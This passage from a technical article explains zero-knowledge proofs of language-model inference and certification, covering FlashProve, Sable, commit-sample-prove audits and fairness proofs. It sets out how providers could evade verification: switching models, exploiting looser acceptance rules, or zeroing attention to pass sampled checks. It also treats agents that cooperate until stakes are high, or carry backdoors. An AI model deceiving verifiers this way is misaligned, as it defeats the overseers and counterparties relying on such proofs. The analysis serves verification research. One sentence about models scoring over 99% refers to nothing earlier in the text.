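The prover's false C commits it to a total of 718, but the true total is 713. The true total has two terms, 5×45 and 8×61. The expression 5 + 3t equals 5 when t = 0 and 8 when t = 1, and 45 + 16t does the same for 45 and 61, so their product contains both terms:

    g(t) = (5 + 3t)(45 + 16t) = 225 + 215t + 48t²
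    g(0) + g(1) = 225 + 488 = 713

The prover sends g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the claimed total. To reach 718, a cheating prover has to send a different expression, such as 225 + 220t + 48t². The verifier then picks a random t, say 7. The true value of g(7) is 26 × 157 = 4,082, but the false expression gives 4,117. Two different quadratic expressions agree for at most two values of t, so the verifier almost always catches a cheating prover.

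The verifier needs only the numbers 26 and 157 for this last comparison. The number 157 is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and the verifier knows all the multipliers. The prover supplies 157 and proves that the committed weights give that sum. The number 26 is a weighted sum of the entries of A, which came from the previous layer of the model, so the prover repeats the procedure for that layer and works back to the customer's text. Each doubling in matrix size adds only one round, so a sum with 4,096 terms takes twelve rounds.

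Each number like 157 reveals a little about the weights. A zero-knowledge system such as FlashProve hides these values with random masks. Sable doesn't mask them, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a secret model. FlashProve's protocol is a type of interactive oracle proof, in which the verifier sends random numbers and reads a few positions in long committed lists.

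Calculating with remainders could let a prover pass off a false result as correct. With p = 7, for example, 15 and 1 leave the same remainder, so a prover could claim that 3 × 5 = 1. Sable uses a prime of only about 2³¹ because GPUs handle such numbers quickly, and a single sum in a language model can reach 2³⁰. Solberg therefore proves, for every step, that the true values stay below the prime. According to the paper, the probability that a false proof passes is about 2⁻¹⁰³, under a standard assumption about the fingerprint function.

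### Tables for the steps that are not multiplication

Between the matrix products, a language model applies functions such as exponentials, which do not reduce to a few additions and multiplications. FlashProve and Sable handle these functions with public tables. An 8-bit input has only 256 possible values, so a table can list the correct output for each. The prover then only has to show that every input–output pair it used appears in the table.

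Sable checks all the pairs at once. With each pair coded as one number and x chosen at random, the prover shows that

    sum over the pairs used of   1 / (x − pair)
    =  sum over the table rows of   (times used) / (x − row)

A pair that is missing from the table adds a term on the left that nothing on the right cancels, so the two sides differ for almost every x. The one exception is when the prover uses the same false pair exactly p times. Its terms then add up to a multiple of p, which counts as 0 when calculating with remainders. Large proofs have enough lookups for this to be a real risk. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Sable makes about 700 billion lookups, more than 300 times its prime, so the software splits them into groups smaller than p.

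So far a live verifier has supplied the random numbers. To produce a proof that anyone can check later, the prover instead computes them from a fingerprint of everything it has already committed to, using the Fiat-Shamir method. In the 2×2 example, r would come from a fingerprint of C. A prover who altered C to suit r = (3, 5) would change the fingerprint and get a different r. The prover could keep trying new versions of C, so the chance of success on each attempt has to be so small that even an enormous number of attempts would almost certainly fail.

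### FlashProve's test on a 400-billion-parameter model

The FlashProve team tested the system on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with about 400 billion parameters. They used a copy that a third party had compressed to 4 bits per weight, so each stored number has one of 16 possible values. Maverick is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token (16.15 billion, according to Solberg). FlashProve's work grows with this smaller number, and the prototype supports only mixture-of-experts models.

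The prover processes about 110 tokens a second on one H100, an Nvidia GPU with 80 GB of memory. According to Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, it reaches this rate by handling 24 requests of 1,024 tokens together, which takes a little under four minutes. A single request runs at about 17 tokens a second and takes about a minute. The machine also needs about 290 GB of ordinary memory because the full model does not fit on the GPU and the software moves the weights through it in sections.

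Each proof is about 19 MB, while 1,024 tokens of English text take up about 4 KB. A service that answered a million such requests a day would produce about 19 TB of proofs. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on a single thread, so a customer with a basic computer waits only slightly longer.

Making a proof takes far more computation than running the model. The team compared FlashProve with vLLM, a program for running language models, on eight H100s with an 8-bit copy of Maverick. Help Net Security reports that the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM across the runs and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong explains in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the comparison is with prompt processing, in which a model reads a finished text in one pass. Writing a reply token by token normally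 takes more GPU time per token than reading one, so the multiple for a whole conversation would probably be lower.

The rate of 110 tokens a second counts all the tokens the model processes inside the proof. In the main benchmark, each proof checks only one generated token and treats the rest of the window as given, so the prover checks 24 generated tokens about every four minutes, or roughly one every nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply under a looser rule, and Ticong reports that the team found no measurable difference in speed. This is plausible because a single pass over a finished text already produces scores at every position.

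One checked token may be enough for a move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the input can ask each model to answer with a single letter, C or D. A third party holding the stakes would have to wait one to four minutes for each proof and then check it.

The team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. They also proved in Lean that a slow reference verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. The fast C++ verifier, which customers would use, has no such guarantee, although the two verifiers gave the same result on every test proof. Help Net Security notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

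FlashProve hides the model's weights but not its architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers. Infobae reports that the time it takes to make a proof could also reveal information about the weights, a problem the team did not address in this version.

### A commitment that wears out

FlashProve's initial set-up takes about 39 minutes. Solberg says one commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches, or about 16.5 million requests at 24 requests per batch. The limit exists because the random masking that hides the weights covers only a limited number of proofs.

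At the measured speed, one H100 would take almost five years to use up a commitment. A provider with 1,000 H100s would use up a commitment in less than two days. The provider could quickly make another, but a property certificate for the old commitment would not apply to the new one. The provider would have to prove either that both commitments contain the same weights or that the property holds for the new one.

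Sable's commitment, by contrast, is a plain fingerprint of the weights that can be used for any number of proofs. If the model is openly published, anyone who has it can recompute the fingerprint. This makes the commitment suitable for checking that a service runs a particular public model, but not for hiding a secret one.

### Other proof systems

In 2024, zkLLM proved single inferences by language models of up to 13 billion parameters in under fifteen minutes. Early in 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* reported a method about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system of the time, measured on one pass through the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. The method used secure multi-party computation, in which several computers work on data that none of them can read alone, and its guarantees differed from those of a zero-knowledge proof.

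According to Infobae, the FlashProve team reports that an earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens on Maverick. They also mention a company, Attestable, which claims 53 to 77 tokens a second on a different model but has not published its code, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

DeepProve, developed at the company Lagrange with university researchers, can split proving across several machines. With several machines, it reaches 1,855 tokens a minute, and verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Because this rate is for a group of machines, it cannot fairly be compared with FlashProve's rate on a single H100.

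Solberg tested Sable on three models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using one RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, an Nvidia workstation GPU. Qwen2.5-32B took 92.5 seconds for a text of 4,096 tokens and 398 seconds for one of 16,384 tokens. At public GPU prices, proving a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents. The main differences from FlashProve are these:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hidden | Not hidden |
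| Models proved | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion parameters) | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-30B-A3B (30 to 33 billion parameters) |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked | One by default, or every token under a looser rule | Every token of the reply |
| Random choice of tokens | Outside the proof | Part of the proof |
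| Proof size | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same tokens, and a FlashProve proof takes 72 to 94 times as long, but these figures use different baselines. Solberg measured against Sable's own program for running the integer version, while the FlashProve team measured against vLLM. A slower baseline makes the multiple smaller, so Sable's lower figures do not show that it is more efficient.

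Sable's proof covers random choices, which prevents a provider from drawing a reply several times and sending whichever suits it best. The customer contributes a random number that determines every draw, so the committed model has only one valid reply. Sable's proof also covers the rule for when the reply ends, whereas a provider using FlashProve could cut a reply short and prove it as a complete one.

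### The model in the proof and the model in service

Both systems prove what the integer version computes, but commercial services normally run the floating-point model. The FlashProve team measured the difference on WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text. According to Solberg, the integer version's highest-scoring token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

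Small differences accumulate over a reply. If two models disagree at 6.8% of positions, and disagreements are independent, the chance that they agree on all 100 tokens of a reply is 0.932¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 1,100. The team also used the integer version to score 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference, without making full proofs. According to Ticong, none of them matched the integer version's first choice at every position.

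An honest provider therefore could not have proved any of those replies under the strict rule, even though it had used the right model. Without a proof, a customer could not tell this provider from one that had switched models.

The provider could remove the gap by serving the integer version itself, but customers would want to know how much worse it is. Solberg found that Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original's first choice at 86.3% of positions. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts real text, was 8.3% higher. The effect on tasks was smaller. The integer versions of the two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems. Replies can differ in wording and still be correct. The FlashProve team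 has not published these task results for its version of Maverick.

When a payoff depends on a model's properties, the integer version doesn't have to closely match the original, as long as the property certificate also covers the integer version. If an auditor tests the floating-point model but the provider proves replies from the integer one, a 95% score on the test doesn't guarantee that the integer model would also score 95%.

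The provider could also keep its floating-point model and ask customers to accept a looser rule. FlashProve's optional setting does this by allowing tokens other than the integer version's first choice. But the looser the rule, the easier it is to cheat. If the rule accepted any of the five highest-scoring tokens, a smaller model from the same family would often pick an accepted token. The provider could then write the reply with the smaller model and run the committed model over the finished text only to make the proof. Under the strict rule, this wouldn't affect the customer, because a reply made up entirely of the committed model's first choices is the reply that model would have written.

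### Checking a random sample of the original computation

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a single-author preprint by an independent researcher, proposes to check the floating-point computation directly. The provider runs its usual software, which records the inputs and outputs of each block of the computation. After the reply is finished, the provider commits to the record, and a fingerprint of the commitment selects a random sample of blocks and tokens. For each selected block, the provider proves in zero knowledge that the recorded output follows from the recorded inputs, within the rounding error the hardware could have caused. Every check starts from recorded inputs, so rounding errors cannot build up from one layer to the next.

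A sample catches a cheat only if enough of the computation is wrong. If a share σ of it is bad, the chance that k random samples all miss the bad part is

    (1 − σ)^k

With σ = 0.5 and k = 105, this probability is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would succeed with a probability of about 2⁻⁴¹, or one in two trillion.

FlashProve gives no guarantee when the fraction of wrong computation or tokens is below the threshold σ, which Song sets to 0.5 by default for both. A provider could therefore replace just under half the tokens of every reply and always pass. Song argues that realistic cheating would change much more than that, since a provider that sends a request to a cheaper model gets almost every block wrong. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would raise the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving by a factor of about 6.6.

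The default may be good enough for a customer who wants to know that a provider is not saving money at their expense. It would be dangerous in a game, because a provider could run the committed model honestly for a long reply and then change the one word that states the move from "cooperate" to "defect". Song lists small changes to the output among the things the system is not meant to prevent.

Another cheat that the guarantee doesn't cover makes the model ignore most of the earlier text in its later layers, by filling in zeros that appear consistent in each local check. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of processing the prompt while only about 4% of the computation counted as bad. Song considers it unlikely in practice because its only purpose would be to defeat this proof system. A provider with enough money at stake might still find it worthwhile.

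The experiments are at an early stage. In tests on five models, the rounding limits never rejected an honest computation, across about 1.85 million blocks of matrix multiplication and 1.96 million other rows. But the main proof with hidden weights was for a small model, the 600-million-parameter Qwen3-0.6B, and took 450 seconds of GPU time. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the prototype proved a narrower statement in 1.49 seconds, with the relevant weights public. Song also has not yet proved that the newest version of the prover is fully zero-knowledge.

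### What the customer knows after checking a proof

A valid FlashProve proof ties a token or a reply to one set of weights and one input, so the customer has to see any instructions the provider added. FlashProve-Next would let the provider commit to such instructions while keeping them hidden, so the customer would know that they had not changed.

The proof doesn't show what the provider's other computers are doing. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with AI pacing requirements, which are limits on how fast companies develop more powerful models. Razzaq explains that regulators could use them to confirm that hardware is serving customers. A regulator would also need to know how many GPUs the provider has and how much work each proof represents, because the provider could prove every reply from one data centre while training a new model in another.

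A valid FlashProve proof also doesn't show that the committed model behaves well. Every proof would still verify if the weights contained a backdoor, if the provider had trained the model to deceive its users, or if the model defected in every game it played.

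## Proving a test score of a hidden model

The simplest property certificate is a proof that the committed model answers at least a stated share of n test questions correctly. A provider that can prove one of the model's replies can prove its replies to all n questions, and comparing those replies with the known answers gives the score.

Certifying a score on n questions takes roughly n times as much computation as proving one inference. Counting the correct answers adds only a few operations per question, while the model needs thousands or billions to produce each answer. The certificate's value depends on who chose the questions and when.

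### From single predictions to test scores

In 2020, cryptographers showed how to prove the accuracy of a hidden decision tree, a model that sorts each case by applying a series of simple tests. Liu, Xie and Zhang (2021) did the same in *zkCNN* for convolutional neural networks, which recognise images by sliding small grids of weights across them. They designed a version of the sumcheck protocol for this sliding operation, which let a network's owner prove a single prediction or the share of a public set of images that the network classified correctly. In *pvCNN*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2022) combined zero-knowledge proofs with homomorphic encryption so that a developer could prove a network's performance on images that several testers wanted to keep private.

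Each of these schemes handles one family of models. South and colleagues built a more general system with ezkl, a toolkit that accepts any model in ONNX, a common file format for neural networks. Their system works in four steps.

1. The toolkit translates the model into a circuit, a long list of simple equations that all hold only if the computation is correct. From the circuit it produces a large proving key for the provider and a small verification key for everyone else.
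2. The provider chooses a test set and runs the model on it in the ordinary way.
3. For each question, the provider makes a zkSNARK showing that the hidden weights produce the recorded answer. Each proof includes a hash of the weights, which serves as the commitment.
4. The provider publishes the proofs as a bundle. A reader verifies them, confirms that they all contain the same hash, and counts the correct answers.

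A user who later doubts one of the model's answers can challenge the provider to prove it with the same keys and the same hash. The provider can answer customers immediately and make proofs only when challenged, but each proof covers only the challenged answer.

The bundle reveals the model's answer to every test question, and a competitor could train a copy on those answers. South and colleagues therefore describe an additional proof that checks all the others and reveals only the final score. This protects the provider, but people outside the company can no longer see which questions the model got wrong. An auditor with the full bundle could discover, for example, that a face-recognition model with a high overall score does much worse on some groups of people.

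In 2024, these proofs were practical only for small models:

| Model | Parameters | Equations in the circuit | Time per proof | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 36,000 | 3.1 seconds | 390 MB |
| LSTM (an older type of text model) | 29,000 | 496,000 | 35 seconds | 4.1 GB |
| Image generator (decoder only) | 1,065,000 | 2.0 million | 142 seconds | 16 GB |
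| nanoGPT (a small language model) | 250,000 | 9.4 million | 2,781 seconds | 219 GB |

Verification took less than three seconds in every case. Proving time depends mainly on how many operations the model performs, which is why nanoGPT took about 20 times as long as an image generator with four times as many parameters. Each nanoGPT proof covers one token, so a test of 1,000 questions with one-token answers would take 32 days to prove on one machine, although several machines could share the work.

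Later systems reduced the resources needed for each proof, and therefore for proving a test score. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) supported 61 types of model layer, enough for every model in the industry benchmark suite MLPerf Edge Inference v4.1. Its proofs were at least three times smaller than zkCNN's. *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Qu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) addressed the image models that zkCNN had covered. FlashProve brought the largest change. At its published speed, one H100 needs about nine seconds per 1,024-token question for a model with 400 billion parameters, while South and colleagues needed 46 minutes per token for a model with 250,000 parameters. The comparison is rough because the hardware differed.

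### Checking fairness while a model is in use

A lender could rule out model switching by giving every loan applicant a proof of inference, but each applicant might wait minutes for a decision. Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed a method that needs less computation and checks a random sample of decisions after they are made.

OATH mainly concerns group fairness, and its standard example is demographic parity. If a lender approves 60% of applicants in one group and 50% in another, the gap is 0.10. The predicate requires this gap to be below a public threshold, such as 0.15. Demographic parity is a limited notion of fairness, because a lender that decided every application by coin toss would satisfy it.

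Before the service opens, the lender commits to its model and proves to an auditor that the gap is below the threshold on a calibration dataset. Each applicant then sends the lender a signed application, receives a signed decision, and sends the auditor a hash of the application, the decision and the random numbers behind it. This takes about 0.23 seconds regardless of the model's size, and the applicant has nothing more to do.

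In the later audit, the lender commits to its records of all applications and proves that the gap across them is below the threshold. The auditor then picks a random sample from each group. For each sampled record, the lender proves that the certified model made the decision and that the record matches the applicant's hash. The auditor learns how many applicants belonged to each group but doesn't see any applications or weights.

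Suppose the lender uses another model for some applicants, or falsifies some records, and this changes the measured gap by ε. The gap is a difference between two approval rates, so at least one of the rates must be wrong by ε/2 or more. In that group, at least a share ε/2 of the records must be bad. If the auditor samples ν records from each group, the chance of missing all the bad ones is at most

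    (1 − ε/2)^ν

Franzese and colleagues recommend checking 7,600 records, or 3,800 from each group. A lender that shifts the gap by 0.01 then has about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection, and one that shifts it by 0.0025 has about a 0.9% chance. (One passage in the paper gives the 5 in a billion figure for 1,000 records per group, but the formula gives 0.7% for that sample size.) The required sample does not grow with the number of applicants, so the audit takes less work per applicant as the service grows.

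Auditing a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, took about 5,000 seconds on a MacBook Pro, most of it spent checking the hashes. Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per query for a neural network with 42.5 million parameters, based on the published speed of another proof system. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) reported proofs of fairness 96 to 161 times faster than OATH's in one set of tests, which ran both methods on the same proof software and machine.

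OATH assumes that the lender cannot invent applicants or collude with real ones, because either would let it fill the records with convenient cases. An audit also comes too late for the people whose applications the lender has already decided. The threat of being caught may deter a lender that expects to stay in business, but it does little to protect against someone who needs to cheat only once.

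### Why a proven score can mislead

A certified score covers only the questions in the test. This is also true of an ordinary exam, but an examiner can usually assume that candidates did not have the questions in advance. That assumption fails for a public benchmark because the provider already has access to the questions.

This is why the models scored over 99% in the audit but below 30% on fresh samples. To see how common the problem is, Luck and colleagues reviewed nine published schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of the six certify accuracy, including zkCNN and the 2020 scheme for decision trees. They are vulnerable when the test set is public, a use their designers suggest. In the other three, the provider chooses the data the proof depends on. One of the colleagues, Nicolas Papernot, had co-written two of the six.

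The three resistant schemes avoid the problem in different ways. OATH checks decisions about real customers, so it can still catch a lender that chose a misleading calibration dataset. FairProof gives each customer a certificate about their own case and needs no test set, but it took about four minutes per query for a network with only 130 parameters. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) requires the provider to commit to its model before it sees the test.

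South and colleagues' system was not among the nine, but it has the same weakness when the provider uses a public benchmark. They wrote that a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". They also recognised part of the problem and suggested that a company or regulator could keep a benchmark off the internet so that developers could not train on it.

### Commit first, then draw the questions

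Luck and colleagues' repair changes the order of events. They call it commit-sample-prove.

1. The provider commits to its model.
2. The auditor draws n fresh cases at random from the kind of cases the model will meet in use, and sends them to the provider.
3. The provider proves the committed model's score on those cases.

The provider cannot fit the model to the questions, because the model is already fixed when the auditor draws them. The score is then an ordinary statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll of randomly chosen voters, and the usual formulas give its margin of error.

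Luck and colleagues' security definition builds this into the goal of the audit. Let the true error rate be the chance that the model gets a fresh case wrong. The auditor would like to pass exactly those models whose true error rate is at most t, but no finite sample can separate a rate just below t from one just above it. The definition therefore includes a margin ε:

    the model should pass if:      true error rate ≤ t
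    the model does pass if:        error rate in the sample ≤ t + ε
    a pass then guarantees that:   true error rate ≤ t + 2ε

With t = 5% and ε = 2%, the auditor accepts a model that gets at most 7% of the sample wrong. A model with a true error rate of 5% or less will almost certainly pass, and one with a rate above 9% will almost certainly fail. Models with rates in between may pass or fail.

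A certified test score is less certain than most cryptographic guarantees because the test sample can be misleading. Luck and colleagues proved that the chance of passing a bad model is at most the chance of a forged proof plus the chance of a misleading sample. The chance of a forged proof may be only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, but if an auditor accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a misleading sample, the certificate has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, however strong the proof system is.

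The auditor also has to limit the number of attempts. If a provider could submit 1,000 bad models, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63%. Failed attempts must count toward the limit, and a fee or waiting period would discourage repeated attempts.

Kang and colleagues had already used the same order of events in a scheme with deposits. The provider commits to its model and the client commits to a test set, so neither can change its choice after seeing the other's. Both deposit money with a third party. The client then reveals the test set, and the provider must prove the promised accuracy or lose its deposit. If it succeeds, the client pays for the service. Luck and colleagues consider this design sound, but note that Kang and colleagues proved no guarantee beyond the client's test set.

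With this repair, the auditor needs new questions for each new model, because an audit normally reveals the questions to the provider. Luck and colleagues suggest three ways to manage this: collecting fresh data regularly, using secure multi-party computation to keep the questions hidden during the audit, or auditing real queries continuously, as OATH does. If a provider updates its model every week, the first option requires a new test set every week.

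The guarantee covers only the kind of cases the auditor draws for the test, so the auditor also has to know what kind of cases the model will be used on. An insurer's auditor might draw test cases from last year's claims, but a flood or a new type of policy could make this year's claims quite different.

### How many questions a certificate needs

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, gives a sample size that works for any model. If the questions are independent random draws, the chance that a model's score on n of them exceeds its true accuracy by ε or more is at most

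    e^(−2nε²)

An auditor who wants this chance to be at most δ can set the expression equal to δ and solve for n:

    n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

For a margin of 0.02 and an error chance of 0.001, this gives

    n = ln(1,000) / (2 × 0.02²) = 6.908 / 0.0008 ≈ 8,635

So about 8,600 fresh questions are enough. If the auditor requires a score of 95%, a model whose true accuracy is 93% or less has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. Luck and colleagues suggest 10,000 questions for the same margin, because they use a version of the inequality that also limits the chance of a score falling too far below the true accuracy, and they round up.

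At FlashProve's published speed of about 110 tokens a second, with one 1,024-token window for each question, the cost would be as follows. These figures are arithmetic, not measurements:

| Margin ε | Fresh questions (δ = 0.001) | Time on one H100 | Size of the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,382 | 3.6 hours | 26 GB |
| 0.02 | 8,635 | 22 hours | 160 GB |
| 0.01 | 34,539 | 89 hours | 660 GB |
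| 0.001 | 3.5 million | About a year | 66 TB |

A provider of a 400-billion-parameter model could easily supply 22 hours on one GPU. The auditor's share is also manageable, since one check takes 21 seconds on a single processor thread. A 24-thread machine running 24 checks at once would verify all 8,635 proofs in about two hours, if it had enough memory.

The questions would need one-token answers, as in a multiple-choice test, because FlashProve's default setting checks one generated token per window. The score would also be for the integer version of the model. For many tests, the auditor would probably spend the most on the questions. Writing 8,635 good medical questions and finding agreed answers could cost far more than a day of GPU time.

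The number of questions needed depends much more on the margin than on the error chance. Halving the margin quadruples it, while reducing the error chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it.

Testing fairness requires larger samples than testing accuracy, because the auditor has to estimate a separate rate for each group, each with its own error. Suppose an auditor wants to pass every model that meets the threshold and fail every model that misses it by more than 0.04, with a 0.001 chance of error in each direction. By Luck and colleagues' formulas, testing accuracy requires about 9,500 cases, while testing demographic parity requires about 41,500 from each group. If one group makes up only 5% of applicants, the auditor would have to draw about 830,000 applicants to get enough of its members, or sample that group separately.

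### Rare failures and one unusual game

For some properties, even a small failure rate is too high. Suppose agent A's owner wants to certify that A cooperates, and an auditor tests the committed model in n freshly drawn games without seeing a single defection. If the true defection rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives the result a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

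    (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n

because ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. After 8,635 games without a defection, the auditor can be 95% confident that A defects in fewer than about 1 in 2,900 games of that kind. To get the bound down to one in a million, the auditor would need three million games. At FlashProve's speed, that would take one H100 almost eleven months and produce 57 TB of proofs.

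A figure of 1 in 2,900 may be good enough for another agent that expects to play A in ordinary games, but it is much less useful to agent B, which will meet A once, in a game worth £100 million.

Suppose the auditor draws 10,000 games from ordinary business, and only one game in 100,000 has stakes that high. The chance that the sample contains no such game is

    (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 90%

The auditor will therefore probably see no defection, even if A defects in every high-stakes game. The certificate would then correctly limit A's defection rate to 3 in 10,000, since A's overall rate is only 1 in 100,000. But A would be certain to defect against B. The limit applies to A's average rate over all the games the auditor might have drawn, and B needs to know what A will do in one particular game.

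B also has reason to think failures are more likely in its game than in ordinary ones. An owner who wanted to exploit other agents would gain little from defecting over £10 and would risk being caught. The most profitable plan would be to cooperate in every small game, collect the certificate, and defect when the stakes were high enough. A larger test could expose this plan only if it included some of the rare high-stakes games.

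The auditor can get a better bound for high-stakes games by sampling them separately, much as OATH samples each group. If A cooperates in all 3,000 sampled games, the 95% upper bound on its defection rate in such games is 1 in 1,000. But few real high-stakes games exist, so the auditor would have to invent most of the 3,000. The bound would then apply to the invented games, and B's real game might differ from all of them in its wording, its history or the identity of the other player. If A's weights contain a backdoor that responds to one of those details, A could cooperate in all 3,000 and still defect against B.

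No sample size removes this problem, because B's game is not a random draw from the auditor's collection. To give B a guarantee, A's owner would have to prove how the committed model moves in that game, or in every game it could be given.

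## Proving a property for every possible input

Agent A's owner may not know in advance which game agent B will play, so a guarantee for B has to take the form

    for all x in R:  the model never does z

where R is a set of inputs, such as all games with stakes up to £100 million, and z is the forbidden action.

Tests can establish this only if they cover every input in R, and R is usually far too large to test in full. Even a 28 by 28 greyscale image with 256 shades per pixel has 256⁷⁸⁴ possible values, a number with 1,889 digits. The proof therefore has to come from reasoning about the weights.

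### One example proves that a flaw exists

A single example proves the opposite claim, that a program does z for at least one input. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) uses this to help security analysts who find a flaw in important software. Criminals can use the details if an analyst publishes them, but the company that makes the software may ignore a private warning.

Their tool, also called Cheesecloth, lets the analyst prove publicly that the flaw exists while keeping the attack secret. It translates the public program into instructions for a simple simulated processor. The analyst then proves in zero knowledge that a secret input makes the program violate a safety rule within a fixed number of steps. The team used it to prove that flaws existed in older versions of two graphics libraries, GRIT and FFmpeg. They also proved that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library,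 had contained the Heartbleed flaw, which leaked private data.

Two runs of a program prove that it leaks if they differ only in their secret inputs but produce different public outputs. Proving that it never leaks requires ruling out every such pair.

Existing tools can do this for some programs, but they raise false alarms. For example, a function might return its secret input if that input is "true", and the opposite of the input if it is "false". It always returns "true" and so reveals nothing, but many tools would flag it because it computes its output from a secret. A tool that guarantees the absence of a fault must never miss a real one, so it has to allow such false alarms. Cheesecloth must instead avoid false alarms, even if it misses real flaws, because a false alarm would become a proof of a flaw that doesn't exist.

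For the same reason, a single move can disprove a claim about all of A's moves. If A defects once and B holds a valid proof of inference for that move, B can show anyone that the model behind A's commitment does not always cooperate.

### FairProof and the region around one applicant

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, proved a "for all" statement about a small region of inputs. Their setting is a company, such as a bank, that makes decisions about customers with a secret neural network f. The property is local individual fairness, which requires the network to treat similar people alike. For a customer with data x*, it is

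    for all x:  if distance(x, x*) ≤ ε,  then  f(x) = f(x*)

The distance excludes sensitive features such as gender, so two applicants with the same finances are at distance 0 whatever their gender. The certificate gives a radius ε within which the decision cannot change, and a larger radius is a stronger guarantee.

The networks use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged. This divides the inputs into regions, and within each region the network is a simple linear formula. For example, suppose a lender's network takes an applicant's income and debt, in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves the loan if this score is positive:

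    score = income + max(0, income − debt) − 2

It has two regions, depending on whether the second term is switched on:

    income > debt:   score = 2 × income − debt − 2
    income ≤ debt:   score = income − 2

An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt of 3 scores 3, so the lender approves the loan. The owner then runs a search to find how far the applicant's data could move before the decision changed. The search starts in the applicant's region and always follows up the nearest line first.

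1. The nearest line is income = debt, 0.71 away. The formula changes there but the decision does not, so the search adds the next region's lines to its list.
2. In that region, the score reaches 0 when income = 2, which is 2 away.
3. The nearest line left on the list is 2 × income − debt = 2, where the first region's formula reaches 0. It is 1.34 away. The decision would change there, so the search stops and reports a radius of 1.34.

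The true radius is 2. The nearest point on the last line has an income of 2.8 and a debt of 3.6, but the first formula doesn't apply there because debt exceeds income. The second formula gives a score of 0.8, so that applicant would still get the loan. An algorithm called GeoCert avoids this error by measuring only to the part of each line that lies in its own region, but this requires an optimisation program that would take a lot of computation to prove in zero knowledge. Yadav and colleagues therefore measure to the whole line, which can make the reported radius too small but never too large.

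To cover a sensitive feature, the owner repeats the search for each of its values and reports the smallest radius. Suppose the lender's network also subtracts 1 from the score of every foreign worker. With the applicant marked as a foreign worker, the search gives a radius of 0.89. This is the smallest radius, so it is the applicant's certificate.

The applicant thus gets a valid fairness certificate from a network that penalises foreign workers. The certificate is correct because this applicant's score stays above the threshold even with the penalty. Someone with an income of 2.5 and a debt of 3 would score 0.5, or −0.5 as a foreign worker, so no positive radius would satisfy the definition. The bias shows up only in certificates for people near the threshold. A lender could also discriminate through a feature that the distance does not treat as sensitive, such as a postcode where many foreign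 workers live.

### Proving the search

The customer cannot see the weights, so the company has to prove that it ran the search correctly. It identifies each region by which ReLUs are switched on, and crossing from one region to the next changes exactly one of them. For each customer, the company proves that

- the first region contains the customer's data and follows from the committed weights
- each distance is correct
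- each new region borders the one before it
- the search classified each line correctly as a change of formula or a change of decision
- the search took the nearest line first at every step.

It also proves that the network made the decision the customer received, so the customer gets both a property certificate and a proof of inference. However, Yadav and colleagues left the commitment out of their implementation. The proof reveals the number of lines the search crossed but nothing else about the weights.

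The networks tested had two hidden layers and at most ten hidden neurons. On a German dataset of loan applications, a proof took 1.17 minutes on average to generate and occupied 43.5 KB, and a customer could check it in seconds. Proofs took longer for networks trained on a dataset of adult incomes because the search crossed more lines. Networks trained with stronger regularisation, which discourages large weights, had larger radii, so an owner can train a network to be easier to certify.

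The method does not scale because the owner has to compute a point inside every region before launch. The maximum number of on–off patterns rises from 1,024 with ten neurons to about a trillion with 40.

Each certificate also covers only the neighbourhood of one input. For the small images above, with shades scaled from 0 to 1, it would take 5⁷⁸⁴ boxes, a number with 548 digits, to cover every possible image if each box let every pixel vary by 0.1 in either direction. Certification would also fail for some boxes, because inputs near a decision threshold can change outcome after a tiny adjustment. Any lender that approves some applicants and rejects others has such a threshold. A useful model therefore cannot give every applicant a radius above some fixed size, and a statement about all inputs has to limit what the model does.

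### Bounds instead of a search

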